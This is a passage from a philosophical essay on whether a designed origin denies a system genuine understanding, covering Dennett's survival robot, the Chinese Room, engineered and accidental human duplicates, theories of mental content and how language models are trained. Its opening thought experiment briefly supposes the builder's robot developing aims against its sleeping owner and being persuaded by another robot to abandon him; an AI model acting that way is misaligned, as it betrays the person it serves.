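Dennett describes a far more capable machine in his book *The Intentional Stance* (1987) to make the comparison with people harder to dismiss. In his example, you want to see the twenty-fifth century, so you arrange to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule needs energy and protection for four centuries. A fixed installation would be vulnerable because somebody might build a motorway through it, so you build a giant robot to carry the capsule around.

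You will be unconscious throughout, so the robot will have to look for energy, recognise danger and make its own plans. If other people have had the same idea, it will have to compete or ally with their robots. It will develop goals you never thought of, and some may work against you. Another robot might even persuade it to stop protecting you and join some other cause.

Anyone who judges the robot by its origin will say that all its aims are derived, however clever it becomes, because it exists only to serve your wish to survive. Dennett answers with Richard Dawkins's description of living things as survival machines for their genes. Genes can't see a predator coming or find food, but they tend to persist when they help to build bodies that can. People can also pursue aims that do nothing for their genes, as anyone who uses contraception does, just as the robot can neglect you. The argument,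 set out in steps, is:

1. If a thing exists because it serves the ends of whatever produced it, its intentionality is only derived.
2. The robot exists because it serves its builder's ends, so its intentionality is only derived.
3. People exist because natural selection built them to preserve genes.
4. So people's intentionality is only derived too.

Someone who denies that the robot has original intentionality because of its origin now faces a dilemma. If she applies the rule in the first step to everything, she must deny her own original intentionality too. If she gives up the rule, the robot's origin no longer counts against it. To escape, she needs a relevant difference between the two makers. The obvious one is that you had a purpose in making the robot, while natural selection has no mind and so had no purpose in producing her.

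The dilemma isn't a problem for Searle, who never accepted the rule. He would ask how the robot works, and if it ran a program, he would deny that it understands anything. The robot is also a poor controlled test because it differs from us in its material and perhaps in how it works, as well as in its maker. The example is still useful because it shows that people tend to apply the rule to machines and forget to apply it to themselves.

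### Whether selection has anything to pass on

Searle's distinction between intrinsic and as-if intentionality offers the natural reply. When biologists say that evolution "wanted" eagles to have sharp eyes, they are speaking as people do when they say that a thermostat thinks it is cold. A road sign can get its meaning from people because people have intrinsic intentionality. If selection has only as-if purposes, our intentionality can't come from it in that way.

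Dennett saw the difficulty. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, who defend original intentionality in *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006), quote him describing the intentionality of genes as "surely a paradigm case of mere as if intentionality". His best answer is that talk about selection's reasons isn't only a metaphor. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but they spread because they pump. This fact about the past would be true even if no biologist had ever mentioned it, and it gives a clear sense to the claim that hearts are *for* pumping.

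That seems right, but a heart isn't *about* blood. At most, selection gives our organs functions, and a function isn't yet a meaning. Perhaps the right functions can add up to a meaning, as teleosemantic theories propose. If so, the meaning first appears in the organism, since nothing earlier in the process had it.

Adams makes a closely related point in a comment under *The Original/Derived Distinction in Criticisms of EMH* (2009), a blog post about the extended mind hypothesis, the idea that notebooks and other tools can be parts of a mind. He accuses Dennett and others of blurring two ways in which content can be derived. Content is causally derived if some process brought about the mind that has it. It is semantically derived if one mind imposes a meaning on a symbol in another. A child's thoughts depend causally on the meals her parents cooked, but they don't get their meaning from the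 meals. Adams says that the first mind on Earth had only non-derived content. He adds that he and Aizawa are not theists, so on their view no earlier mind existed that could have imposed a meaning on it.

Dennett's best reply is that meaning can be derived from something that isn't a mind. In another passage that *Defending Non-Derived Content* quotes, he says that our intentionality is real but "derived from the intentionality of natural selection". He is clear that selection represents nothing. But if a process that represents nothing can produce creatures that represent horses, then meaning can begin where there was none before, as believers in original intentionality thought it had.

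John Haugeland argued that intentionality must originate somewhere. *The Original/Derived Distinction in Criticisms of EMH* quotes his comparison of derived intentionality with the image in a photocopy, which must ultimately come from something that isn't a photocopy. Dennett can agree and put natural selection at the start of the chain. But on Haugeland's definition, intentionality is derived only if it comes from something else *with the same content*. Natural selection never had a thought about horses, so Jones's thought about a horse can't be derived from it in this sense.

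Suppose that in 2290 the robot registers that a river is about to flood the valley where it has parked. You are asleep and have never heard of the river, so this state isn't a copy of any thought of yours. That doesn't quite make it original under the definition, because a new English sentence can also express a thought nobody has had before, even though all its words have borrowed meanings. It matters whether the robot's symbols for rivers and floods mean anything apart from what you assigned to them.

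Adams thinks they could. In the same comment, he says that making a mind out of a machine would require symbols that are meaningful to the system because of its own interactions with its environment, and not only to its programmers. This condition is demanding, and the Chinese Room as Searle describes it presumably fails it. But it concerns what the symbols do for the machine, and two of Dennett's firmest critics don't treat the fact that somebody built a machine as a reason to deny it a mind.

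A note in *Defending Non-Derived Content* makes another objection. Even if human development produces some innate representations, they are not representations for the genes, because genes don't use them. Dennett could answer that a device can serve somebody who never looks at it, as a burglar alarm protects a family on holiday. He would be right about serving, but the alarm means "intruder" because people installed it to mean that, and genes have installed nothing in that sense. The objection also distinguishes us from the robot less than one might expect, because while you are unconscious, the robot is using its maps of the valley and they are no use to you as representations.

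The makers still differ in one way, because you can decide what the robot's states mean, and natural selection couldn't do that for ours. The robot may therefore have assigned meanings that we lack, but it doesn't follow that it has no others. Andy Clark makes the same point about Otto's notebook in a passage that a commenter quotes under the post. He argues that the marks' resemblance to English words needn't prevent them from also having intrinsic content through their role in a larger system. Similarly, a police handler can decide that when her dog sits down, it means "explosives". Her decision gives the sitting a meaning in police work without changing what the dog smells.

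### The modest conclusion and the strong one

Dennett's comparison allows two conclusions. Someone confident that human thoughts have original intentionality should reject the rule about origins and conclude only that a system can have original intentionality even if it was made by something with its own purposes. Dennett accepts what the rule implies about people and draws the stronger conclusion that nothing has original intentionality.

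The modest conclusion is enough to judge the designer objection, and the strong one wouldn't save the objection either. If all intentionality is derived, then so is the operator's when he reads his English instructions. Having derived intentionality therefore can't explain why he understands English and the room doesn't understand Chinese.

The strong conclusion needs its own support, and Dennett and Haugeland offer the example of a shopping list. A list on paper has derived intentionality. They argue that if you leave the paper at home and remember the items instead, the record in your memory has "exactly the same status" as the written list, and its intentionality is no more original.

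The two lists have a lot in common, but the paper one affects the shopping only if somebody reads it. If somebody in the head had to read the memory, that reader would need memories too, and so on without end. Dennett would reply that nobody reads the memory, and that the ink and the brain state both stand for milk because of their role in getting milk bought. This may be a good theory of where their content comes from, but it doesn't show that the memory borrowed its content from somebody else, which is what "derived" meant when we applied it to road signs.

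Adams and Aizawa identify four claims in Dennett's discussion: that humans lack original intentionality, that they have only derived intentionality, that there is no distinction between the two, and that original intentionality doesn't exist. *Defending Non-Derived Content* argues that Dennett fails to establish any of these claims for the contents of thoughts. It also makes little sense to claim that humans have only derived intentionality if it is no different from original intentionality.

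The most charitable answer is that Dennett borrows his opponents' distinction to show that it collapses. *The Original/Derived Distinction in Criticisms of EMH* reads him roughly this way, as "something of a fictionalist" who doesn't believe in derived intentionality either, although he thinks that talk of beliefs can respond to real patterns in the world. This reading makes him more consistent, but it is hard to reconcile with his flat statement that our intentionality is derived in just the same way as that of our books and maps.

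The same post mentions a problem that Adams and Aizawa call the "lone thinker", which they say Dennett never properly faces. If having beliefs depends on being interpreted by someone, a person with no interpreter would seem to have none. Dennett can, and probably should, reply that the patterns in her behaviour exist even if nobody is there to use them for predictions. But a belief that she has regardless of any interpreter sounds rather like an original one.

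His critics also face a problem, because some of the content in our minds may well be derived. A comment under the post reports examples from David Chalmers and Justin Fisher. A belief you call to mind may take its content from a stored belief, and imagination may take its content from perception. Adams and Aizawa would have to explain why these cases don't count against their view. Whether or not they can, the examples are useful for thinking about the Chinese Room. When you recall that whales are mammals, the thought may get its content from a stored belief, and you still understand it. Derived content is evidently compatible with understanding, at least when it comes from another state of the same mind.

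### A woman assembled from a plan

Dog breeding is the closest everyday case of giving a mind a conscious designer. Searle says that we credit dogs with intentionality because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and because their eyes, noses and skin are evidently made of stuff like ours. Neither reason involves breeders. People bred sheepdogs for their own purposes, but nobody thinks this makes a sheepdog's perception of a sheep less its own than a wolf's. But breeders began with animals that could already perceive things, just as the girl who learned Chinese could before her teacher taught her.

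Engineers could remove that difference by starting with chemicals. They draw up a plan for an adult woman, Ana, that gives the position of every molecule, including those of a brain like a fluent Chinese speaker's, then assemble her and wake her up. Her neurons have axons and dendrites and work exactly as they would in a woman who was born. The textbook passage *Artefacts* predicts that people like her would have pains and purposes, and on Searle's principle about duplicating causes, she should be able to think.

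Ana's case changes more than the maker, though, because she also has no past. She has never eaten a hamburger or met a Chinese speaker. On some theories, a state needs the right history to have any content, so her first words would mean nothing. The same would be true of Swampman, a duplicate of a person that comes about by accident. Swampman has no designer, so the objection in both cases is to the missing history, not to the designer.

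A cleaner comparison is between Ana and an accidental duplicate of her. The two women have the same molecules in the same arrangement, and neither has a past, but only Ana was designed. The credit version implies that the understanding behind Ana's Chinese belongs to her engineers, although her double, who has no engineers, says the same things in the same way. If the inheritance version treats a conscious maker as necessary, it implies that Ana understands Chinese and her double doesn't. Both results are hard to believe, because when the women read a menu, the same events take place in both brains and the engineers are no longer involved.

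Someone might still say that understanding depends on origin, as being a genuine banknote does. A perfect forgery isn't genuine, even if no examination could tell it apart from a real note. We can test this suggestion by imagining that both women live in Chengdu for ten years, renting flats, arguing with their landlords and learning new words from their neighbours. Each now has plenty of history, but engineers still planned Ana and not her double. If Ana understands her landlord by then, a conscious designer doesn't prevent understanding, and if her double understands her own landlord, understanding doesn't require a conscious designer.

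These are judgements about an imaginary case, and someone who thinks that understanding requires a soul may reject them. But then Ana would fail to understand because she has no soul, and her double would fail for the same reason. Many religious people believe that a conscious God designed human beings, and they don't infer that only God understands what they say. An atheist who came to share their belief wouldn't have to wonder whether she had understood English until then.

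### Replacing neurons with chips

Zenon Pylyshyn's 1980 thought experiment resembles Ana's case but tests something else. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it, surgeons replace more and more of your brain cells with integrated circuit chips, each with the same inputs and outputs as the cell it replaces. Pylyshyn says you would in all likelihood go on speaking exactly as you do now, "except that you would eventually stop meaning anything by it". What other people took for words would become mere noises to you. He meant this as a criticism of Searle, whom he accused of treating intentionality as a substance that the brain secretes.

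The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a variation that brings back the Chinese Room. A patient, again called Otto, has a disease that disables a neuron. Surgeons put an artificial neuron beside it, which Searle operates by radio from his room. When the neighbouring neurons stimulate the device, a light comes on, and Searle follows his program to work valves and switches that make the device release the right chemicals into Otto's brain. Neither man knows about the other. As the disease progresses, Searle takes over more and more of Otto's neurons. If he keeps up, Otto's behaviour never changes. Would Otto ever notice anything, and if so, when?

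Chalmers finds it implausible that one system should have a basic mental property that another lacks if we could gradually turn the first into the second, or switch back and forth between flesh and silicon. Gradual change alone doesn't show that the two systems share the property, since small steps can add up to a real difference, as when a man goes bald one hair at a time. It is harder to explain how understanding could be lost when nothing appears to change along the way. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. If understanding stopped suddenly as they were replaced, replacing a single neuron would end it. If it faded, at some stage the patient would only half understand her own sentences while still telling everyone, as fluently as before, that she understood them perfectly.

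Searle has a reason to accept this odd result. He imagined a man operating water pipes connected like the synapses of a Chinese speaker's brain, and argued that copying the formal pattern of the neurons' firing would leave out the causal powers that matter. But a device that sets off real neurons has at least some of a neuron's causal powers, and Searle doesn't say which of them produce understanding. A more precise account of intentionality would help here, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist Howard Gardner complained that Searle owed his readers one.

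The experiment is a confounded test of whether designed origin matters, because the chips differ from the neurons in material as well as in being made in a factory. Otto's case adds a man and a program to the chain of causes. If the patient stopped meaning what she said, we would suspect the silicon or the program first. A cleaner experiment would replace each neuron with a living one that technicians had grown to the same specification. This would change who made her brain but keep its material, its organisation and her past the same. It is hard to think of any reason, including Searle's, why she would stop understanding English.

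### Judgements about made and evolved minds

Psychologists could put the question to the public. Two groups would read the same description of a creature's body, behaviour and past, except that one group would learn that engineers had designed it and the other that it had evolved. Both groups would then say whether the creature understood what people told it. Comparing a robot with an alien wouldn't be good enough, because readers tend to picture the robot as metal and the alien as flesh, which might explain any difference in their answers.

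Some published experiments come close to this design but vary other things. *Do you believe that aliens feel pain?* (2023) studied how people attribute experiences to others. It divided participants into five groups, each of which read a short story and answered three to six questions. In four of the groups, the story was about an encounter between an alien and a human, and participants made likelihood judgements about it. The study tested whether people rely mainly on appropriate behaviour and a body of the right physical composition. These factors are close to Searle's two reasons for crediting dogs with intentionality, and neither concerns who made the creature.

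In *Mind Perception of Robots Varies With Their Economic Versus Social Function*, Wang and Krumhuber (2018) varied the purpose robots were designed for. In two studies, people attributed more capacity for emotional experience to robots with a social function than to robots with an economic one, but not more capacity for cognition. Understanding a language seems closer to cognition than to emotion. All the robots had designers, so the studies don't show whether people would have rated an evolved creature differently.

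Experiments like these measure people's judgments, not whether a room understands Chinese. But the result about social robots suggests why a designer's intentions might seem relevant. Someone who hears that engineers built a robot for companionship may reasonably guess that they gave it some way of responding to feelings. If a toymaker tells you that she built a doll to play six recorded phrases, you learn a good deal about what the doll can understand, because you learn how it works, which you could also have learned by opening it.

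## Checking what each theory of meaning says about origin

Ana, the woman engineers assembled from a plan, has the same brain as her accidental double, so it is hard to believe that only one of them could understand a menu. But this is a judgement about an imaginary case, and a good theory of meaning might give us reason to reject it. Philosophers disagree about what gives a state its content, or what it is about. According to some theories, a thing's past is irrelevant to its content, so it can't matter whether a designer was involved. If the past determines content, as other theories claim, we have to ask whether a designer's intentions are the kind of history that can provide it.

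### Content from conscious experience

Searle ties original intentionality to consciousness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* lists him as an influence on a family of theories that say some intentional states are made up of conscious experiences and all others are related to experience in some important way. Terence Horgan and John Tienson stated the central claim in 2002 (quoted in *Phenomenology and Perceptual Content*), arguing that phenomenology, or what an experience is like for the person who has it, is enough by itself to determine one kind of intentionality, which is found throughout human mental life. Horgan applied this to the Chinese Room in 2013, writing that its real moral is that genuine original intentionality requires inner states with an "intrinsic phenomenal character that is inherently intentional" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia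 of Philosophy).

On this view, a system's origin matters only if it affects whether the system is conscious. Ana and her double have brains that work the same way, so both could have thoughts. Searle would deny that the room is conscious. Somebody who thinks the right program could produce consciousness might disagree, but neither would need to know who wrote the program.

The theory of phenomenal intentionality best supports the first premise of the inheritance version of the designer objection, that conscious designers pass intentionality on, but it also gives a clear reason to reject the conclusion. Uriah Kriegel's *The Phenomenal Intentionality Research Program* holds that intentionality enters the world with a certain kind of conscious experience and can then be "passed around" to things that have no experiences. A conscious designer could presumably pass some to a rulebook. But the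 rulebook would still lack the experience that Horgan requires, so it would have a meaning without grasping it, like the letter about the sick father.

Conscious experience may not determine what somebody understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which you hear "What is the sum of 5 and 7?" and answer "12", although your conscious experience was of understanding "What is the sum of 10 and 14?" If experience determines what you understood, you understood the second question and answered it wrongly. It seems at least as natural to say that you understood the first question and had a very odd experience while answering it. Horgan could reply that such a mismatch is impossible, but he would need an argument for that.

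### Content from links between symbols

According to conceptual role theories, an internal state gets its content from its relations to the system's other internal states. A state of a computer might represent kiwis because it is linked to states for "bird" and "flightless", and perhaps to images of typical kiwis. The state for "flightless" would get its content by combining negation with a state for the ability to fly, and so on through a vast network that resembles a mental dictionary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes Schank's work among these approaches, along with that of William Rapaport, who has long argued that understanding consists in linking symbols, such as Chinese words, to concepts that are themselves symbols in the system.

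The contents would be the same whether a programmer typed in the links between concepts, a child picked them up, or lightning produced them. Ana therefore understands the menu as soon as she wakes, and so does her double. The room is harder to judge because the answer depends on how its rulebook works. Block's table of ready-made replies has no links between concepts, but a rulebook for working out whether the man ate his hamburger may have many.

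But one set of links can fit several subjects. Suppose a programmer writes a program to keep the standings in a chess league by recording who beat whom, awarding points and sorting the players. A draughts league with the same number of players and the same results would put the program through the same states, so nothing in the relations among those states makes them about chess. Jerome Wakefield has argued more generally that computational accounts of meaning suffer from a damaging indeterminacy.

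The programmer had chess in mind, which settles how people should read the printout. But the program would do nothing differently if she had been thinking about draughts, so her thought hasn't given it any understanding of the difference between the two games.

Stevan Harnad's 1990 paper *The Symbol Grounding Problem* gave a general form of this difficulty its usual name. Someone who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary will go from one meaningless string to another without end. Harnad asked how a system's meanings could be intrinsic to the system, "rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads". A meaning that exists only in the designer's head is parasitic in this way.

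Harnad's solution was to give the system senses and limbs, so that it can pick out the things its symbols refer to and act on them. Once a system can recognise horses and stripes for itself, it can learn the word "zebra" from a description. Harnad allows that some of the detectors this requires may be inborn, as they are in animals, so it seems a designer could install them. She would then be contributing a working detector, which the system can use when she isn't there to interpret anything.

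### Putting the room inside a robot

Proponents of the robot reply to Searle propose much the same remedy. They concede that a computer shut in a room can't know what a hamburger is, and suggest putting it in a robot that can see, move and handle things. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, the idea is that the agent's causal relations to things in the outside world would ground its symbols.

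Searle answers by imagining the room, with himself in it, inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from a television camera, and some that he hands out drive the motors that move the robot's arms and legs, but he is unaware of this. He has more symbols but still doesn't know what any of them mean. Lee's *The Robot Reply* (2002) quotes his conclusion that such a robot has "no intentional states at all".

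As with the memorised rulebook, this is good evidence about the man but much weaker evidence about anything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone asking the robot in Chinese what it sees. The robot might say that it sees an old friend, but if someone telephones Searle and asks him the same question in English, he will say that he sees the same four walls. The encyclopedia adds that if the robot smashed up Tokyo, Searle would not be guilty of anything. These examples show that asking Searle is a poor way to find out whether the robot sees or intends anything, though they don't show that it does.

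Jerry Fodor objected in 1980 that Searle had shown only that a man passing symbols is the wrong kind of causal connection. It doesn't follow that every connection is wrong, though Fodor admitted that nobody knew which ones were right. By 1991 he was arguing instead that a symbol must directly cause the next step, with no man in between, so Searle's room doesn't run the program in the relevant sense. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate criticism of his argument. Searle seems to have the stronger position, because human clerks carried out programs by hand before electronic computers existed.

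The robot reply also creates a problem for defenders of strong AI. Tim Crane, who endorses a version of it, points out that accepting the reply means conceding that thinking can't be symbol manipulation alone. If the robot understands and a sealed computer running the same program doesn't, the program isn't sufficient for understanding. Crane adds that if Searle memorised the rules and then lived among Chinese people, he would soon realise what the symbols meant. That's plausible, but he would be learning with his own eyes and ears, as any immigrant does, and the rules might contribute very little.

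According to the philosopher David Leech Anderson, the most popular theories of intentionality allow a machine to have genuine intentional states if its internal functional states have the right causal connections to the world. The right connections could include past ones. If a theory depends only on what would cause a state now, as in Fodor's later work, then a camera works equally well whoever installed it, and Ana can think about hamburgers before she has encountered one. If the theory requires actual contact, she can't do so on her first morning, and neither can her double. The engineers' purposes don't matter on either kind of theory. A designer may be one link in a causal chain, as Putnam's programmers were between the machine and its apples, but intentionality depends on whether the chain is of the right kind.

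Causal theories have trouble accounting for mistakes, which explains why some philosophers turned to history. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), Joan sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. If a state represents whatever causes it, then her state, which the fox caused, must mean "cat or small fox", and she hasn't made a mistake.

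The same difficulty affects information. Fred Dretske said that one state "indicates" another when it carries information about it. On his strict definition, a state indicates that there is a cat only if the probability of a cat is one, given that state and normal background conditions. A state therefore cannot indicate a cat that isn't there. But people do have false beliefs, so something must set a standard that Joan's state can fail to meet.

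### Letting prediction set the standard

Dennett bases the standard on interpretation. *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (Vermaas, Carrara et al., 2010) sets out his three ways of predicting behaviour. From the physical stance, we predict a thing's behaviour from its physical state and the laws of nature. From the design stance, we assume that its parts have functions and that they work, which makes a radio easier to predict. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly. For Dennett, if we can predict that Joan will put out a saucer of milk by supposing that she believes there is a cat, then she does believe it, and her belief is false because the animal is a fox.

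In Dennett's example, a coin machine takes on a new meaning in Panama, whatever its designers intended. But Vermaas and colleagues point out that Dennett doesn't consistently set designers aside. When he takes the design stance towards a chess computer, he seems to rely on knowing how its programmers meant it to work. Vermaas and colleagues therefore propose two versions of the design stance, one that refers to a designer's goals and beliefs and one that refers only to the functions of parts.

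Knowing what a designer wanted can make a machine easier to predict, as with the toymaker's doll, but if the machine does something else, Dennett judges it by what it does. On his view, Ana and her double have the same beliefs. The room could have beliefs too if it works quickly enough, although Dennett would call its intentionality derived, as he calls everyone's.

Block's table is a problem for the view that successful prediction is enough for having beliefs. Anyone talking to the table could predict its replies by treating it as Aunt Bertha, so on this view it would have her beliefs. The table's impossible size doesn't answer the objection, because Block needs the table only to be logically possible.

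### A frog and its mistakes

According to teleosemantic theories, the standard comes from a system's history. When something small and dark moves past a frog, the frog's visual system produces an internal signal, and the frog darts out its tongue. Ancestral frogs that did this often caught food and left more descendants, which is why frogs still do it. The tongue-darting mechanism therefore has the function of supplying food, just as hearts have the function of pumping because pumping is why they spread. The mechanism keeps that function even on days when the frog catches nothing.

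Ruth Millikan derives the content of the frog's signal from what the mechanism that uses it needs. That mechanism can feed the frog the way it fed the frog's ancestors only if there is food when and where the signal occurs. So the signal means something like "frog food here, now". If somebody flicks a lead pellet past the frog, the signal misrepresents the pellet as food.

Karen Neander disagreed, arguing that selection can't have favoured a frog's visual system for responding to nutrition, because the system can't detect nutrition. It responds to small, dark, moving things, and on her theory that is what its signal represents. A frog that snaps at the pellet has therefore represented it correctly, even though the pellet isn't nutritious. A frog with a damaged thalamus may try to catch an experimenter's hand, and it does misrepresent what is in front of it.

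Fodor argued from cases like the frog's that functions can't determine content, because we can describe the same function in several ways. Millikan and Neander each have a principled answer, but their answers conflict. Their disagreement is a weakness, although both agree that the frog's ancestry helps determine what its signal is about.

Thoughts about hamburgers are harder for teleosemantics to explain, because hamburgers played no part in human evolution. Most of its proponents reply that learning or culture can also establish functions. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no naturalistic theory yet clearly explains how people think about democracy, quarks or even carburettors. Applying teleosemantics to a Chinese conversation therefore means extending it well beyond the cases it handles best.

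### Whether a designer can supply a function

If history gives the frog's signal its content, that may seem to support the inheritance version of the designer objection, because artefacts have functions too. A laptop's trackpad has the function of moving the cursor because somebody designed it or uses it to do that.

Teleosemantic theorists want to explain original intentionality, so they can't appeal to functions that depend on somebody's intentions without presupposing what they are trying to explain. Design therefore can't be how intentionality began, but this leaves open whether design can give content to a new system in a world that already has minds.

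According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske agreed with Searle in 1985 that adding machines don't literally add, since we do the adding by using them. He emphasised natural selection and learning as the sources of genuine content. A fuel gauge, like the coin machine, has its job only because people gave it one. But a rat can learn that a certain tone precedes food. One of its inner states then sends it to the food tray because that state indicated food in the past, and nobody had to assign the state that job.

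It follows that Dretske's objection to most machines isn't that they have designers. If an engineer built a robot that learned about its surroundings as the rat does, its states could apparently acquire content through that learning. She would have designed the ability to learn without choosing what each state came to mean. (Whether training gives a language model this kind of history is a separate question.)

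Millikan's theory gives designers a larger role. On her account, a new thing can derive a function from whatever produced it. For example, an octopus has mechanisms whose function is to camouflage it by changing the pattern on its skin. On an unfamiliar seabed, they may produce a pattern that no octopus has ever displayed, and that pattern has the function of hiding the octopus there. Similarly, an inventor's intention has the function of bringing about what she intends, so her new device derives a function from that intention. Millikan avoids circularity by explaining the inventor's own intentions by selection and learning.

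Nicholas Shea also allows functions to come from design. His 2018 theory normally requires natural selection, learning or a contribution to the system's own survival to have stabilised what the system does, but design can take their place. The system's internal parts must still have relations to the environment that the system can exploit, such as carrying information about it. For Shea, a designer's intention is therefore not enough even for representation.

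### Swampman, who has no past

The best-known objection to teleosemantics is Donald Davidson's 1987 case of Swampman, a perfect physical replica of Davidson produced by a chance collision of particles. Davidson's friends notice no difference and find what Swampman says witty and interesting. But Swampman has no history of evolution or learning, so on the standard teleosemantic theories his parts have no functions and his states have no content. They imply that he has no opinions about philosophy and doesn't even see the people he is talking to.

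Many people find it incredible that Swampman would have no thoughts. Some teleosemantic theorists agree and change their account of functions. Bence Nanay holds, roughly, that a trait's function is to do whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness, regardless of what its ancestors did. Swampman can have thoughts on this account, which critics have attacked heavily.

Neander instead tried to explain the intuition away. In nature, anything as intricate as an eye comes from selection, so we are used to inferring functions from the way things look. This habit misleads us when we consider Swampman.

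She and Millikan also compared intentionality with water. In 1700 people could imagine water that wasn't H2O, but we later learned that only H2O could be water. Similarly, Swampman may seem to have beliefs only because we don't yet know what beliefs are. Biology already has categories that depend on history. A perfect replica of your daughter, for instance, wouldn't be your offspring.

This reply shows that the teleosemantic verdict is possible, but it doesn't make it very likely. Chemists identified water with H2O because its composition explains how it behaves. Swampman's present brain explains his next sentence as well as Davidson's brain explains the same sentence from Davidson, so history seems to add nothing to the explanation. A teleosemantic theorist can answer that history explains why people's inner states fit the world so well, while Swampman's fit it only by an enormous coincidence.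 That is a fair point about how his states came to fit the world, but it is less clear why their origin should stop them from being beliefs.

Papineau argues instead that teleosemantics is a theory of what intentional states are in the actual world, so a merely possible Swampman can't refute it, even if he would have beliefs. Peter Schulte objects that if Swampman could have beliefs without any history of selection, the theory hasn't reduced beliefs to states with such a history.

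Consciousness makes the problem worse. Many philosophers think that a person's experience at a given moment depends only on her physical state at that moment. If so, Swampman experiences red when he looks at a tomato. Presumably it then seems to him that there is something red, which looks like a state with content. Dretske denied that experience depends only on present physical state, while Neander and Papineau denied that consciousness requires genuine intentional states.

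The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stipulates that God didn't create Swampman and that no machine copied him from Davidson, which matters because either origin might have given him functions. Ana's engineers meant her eyes to see and her memory to store what she learned. If designed functions count, her states may have content from the moment she wakes, while her accidental double's states have none. This is the only theory considered here on which a designer counts directly in a system's favour. If only selection and learning count, both women start without content, as Swampman does, and acquire it as they learn.

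The table sets out what each theory implies. Its last column concerns Ana on her first morning, and "thoughts" there means states with content.

| Theory | Does history matter? | Is a designer's intention enough? | The room | A designed duplicate of a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness-based | Only if it affects consciousness | No | No understanding, unless running the program produces consciousness | Has thoughts if she is conscious |
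| Conceptual role | No | No | May understand if its rules link symbols richly enough | Has thoughts |
| Causal or informational | Only if the theory requires past contact | No | Doesn't understand while sealed; a robot might | Has thoughts, or must first meet what they are about |
| Interpretation-based | No | No | Understands if treating it as an agent predicts it well and it is fast enough | Has thoughts |
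| Teleosemantics, counting only selection and learning | Yes | No | Its symbols have only the functions people assign to them | Has no thoughts until she learns |
| Teleosemantics, also counting design | Yes | At most for content, and not always for that | Its symbols may represent things; whether it understands is a further question | May have thoughts at once |

### The insect catchers

Even if design can supply content, it doesn't supply understanding. Suppose an engineer builds two identical machines that snap at small, dark, moving things, one to catch wasps for a beekeeper and the other to catch flies for a restaurant. If designed functions fix content, the machines' signals differ in meaning, and catching a fly is a mistake for the beekeeper's machine but a success for the restaurant's.

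But the beekeeper's machine can't use this difference. It can't notice that it has caught the wrong insect, look more carefully next time, or conclude anything about wasps. The engineer's intention determines what counts as an error, but it doesn't give the machine any grasp of the error. The inheritance version of the designer objection requires the intention to do both.

Functions that owe nothing to a designer don't guarantee understanding either. Dretske discusses marine bacteria with tiny internal magnets. Oxygen poisons them, and by following the Earth's magnetic field the magnets guide them down into mud that contains very little of it. If somebody uses a bar magnet to lead them up to their deaths, they seem to have misrepresented where the safe mud is. On Millikan's theory, arguably every living thing has representations. Tyler Burge considers this much too liberal, but even someone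 who accepts it needn't think that a bacterium understands what oxygen is. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* says that these theories are not usually about how we grasp or understand meanings.

Ana understands things, if anyone with a brain like hers does. But if her engineers' intentions help give her thoughts their content, they do so by giving her brain a function, and the engineers can assign that function without knowing any more Chinese than the Portuguese-speaking programmer did.

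## Judging systems that were trained instead of written by hand

The people who make large language models are in much the same position as the Portuguese-speaking programmer, who produces a rulebook for Chinese that she can't read. Roger Schank's group wrote down what people know about restaurants as rules for their program to use. The makers of a language model write a procedure that fits billions of numbers to other people's text, and the model uses those numbers in place of handwritten rules. The designer objection is easy to state for a program like Schank's, because a person wrote every rule, but it is much less clear who the designer of a language model is.

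### How the numbers replace the rules

SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's language program, is a good example of the older method of writing systems by hand. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes its hand-coded rules for parsing a command, working out where a block is after a move, and moving it. One axiom is that no two blocks can be in the same place at once. If SHRDLU rejects a reading of a sentence because of that axiom, a programmer thought of that reason and typed it in.

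Nobody types such rules into a language model. Its makers begin with a network whose parameters are more or less random, and collect a huge amount of text, which software cuts into word-pieces. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The software turns each word-piece in a passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers.
2. The model combines these vectors and assigns a probability to every word-piece that might come next.
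3. The procedure compares these probabilities with the word-piece that the author actually wrote.
4. It adjusts the parameters slightly, so that the author's word-piece would have been more probable.

Suppose a passage reads "He stormed out without paying for his", and the next word is "hamburger". If the model gave "hamburger" a probability of 1%, training might adjust its parameters so that the probability rises to 1.01%. That single change teaches the model almost nothing. But GPT-3, released by OpenAI in 2020, has more than 100 billion parameters and was trained on hundreds of billions of words. After this much training, such a model can often answer questions about a restaurant story it has never encountered. It contains no written rule about burned hamburgers that an engineer could look up to explain its answers.

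Most companies then add a shorter stage called fine-tuning. They may train the model on examples of good answers, or pay people to rate its answers and adjust the parameters to make the preferred answers more likely. The second method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. When somebody uses the model, it picks each word-piece with some randomness, favouring the more probable ones.

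Searle's argument still applies to a system trained in this way. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that Searle aimed his criticism at both neural networks and programs with explicit symbols, whereas Harnad's symbol grounding problem was about the latter. The finished parameters and the instructions for using them make up a program, and an immortal man with enough paper could carry it out.

### Four candidates for the designer

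The engineers have the best claim to be the designers in the ordinary sense, because they chose the size of the network, the training text and the way of measuring errors. But they didn't decide what the model should say about hamburgers, and they may know nothing about many of the subjects it can discuss.

The people who wrote a model's training text, like those who wrote the Portuguese-speaking programmer's library, understood what they wrote but weren't designing anything. A woman who reviewed a burger bar online in 2009 resembles someone who crosses a park on her way to work. If thousands of people take the same short cut, they wear a path in the grass. Each of them is going somewhere on purpose, but none of them designs the path. The parks department influences its route by deciding where to put the gates, as engineers influence a model by choosing how to train it.

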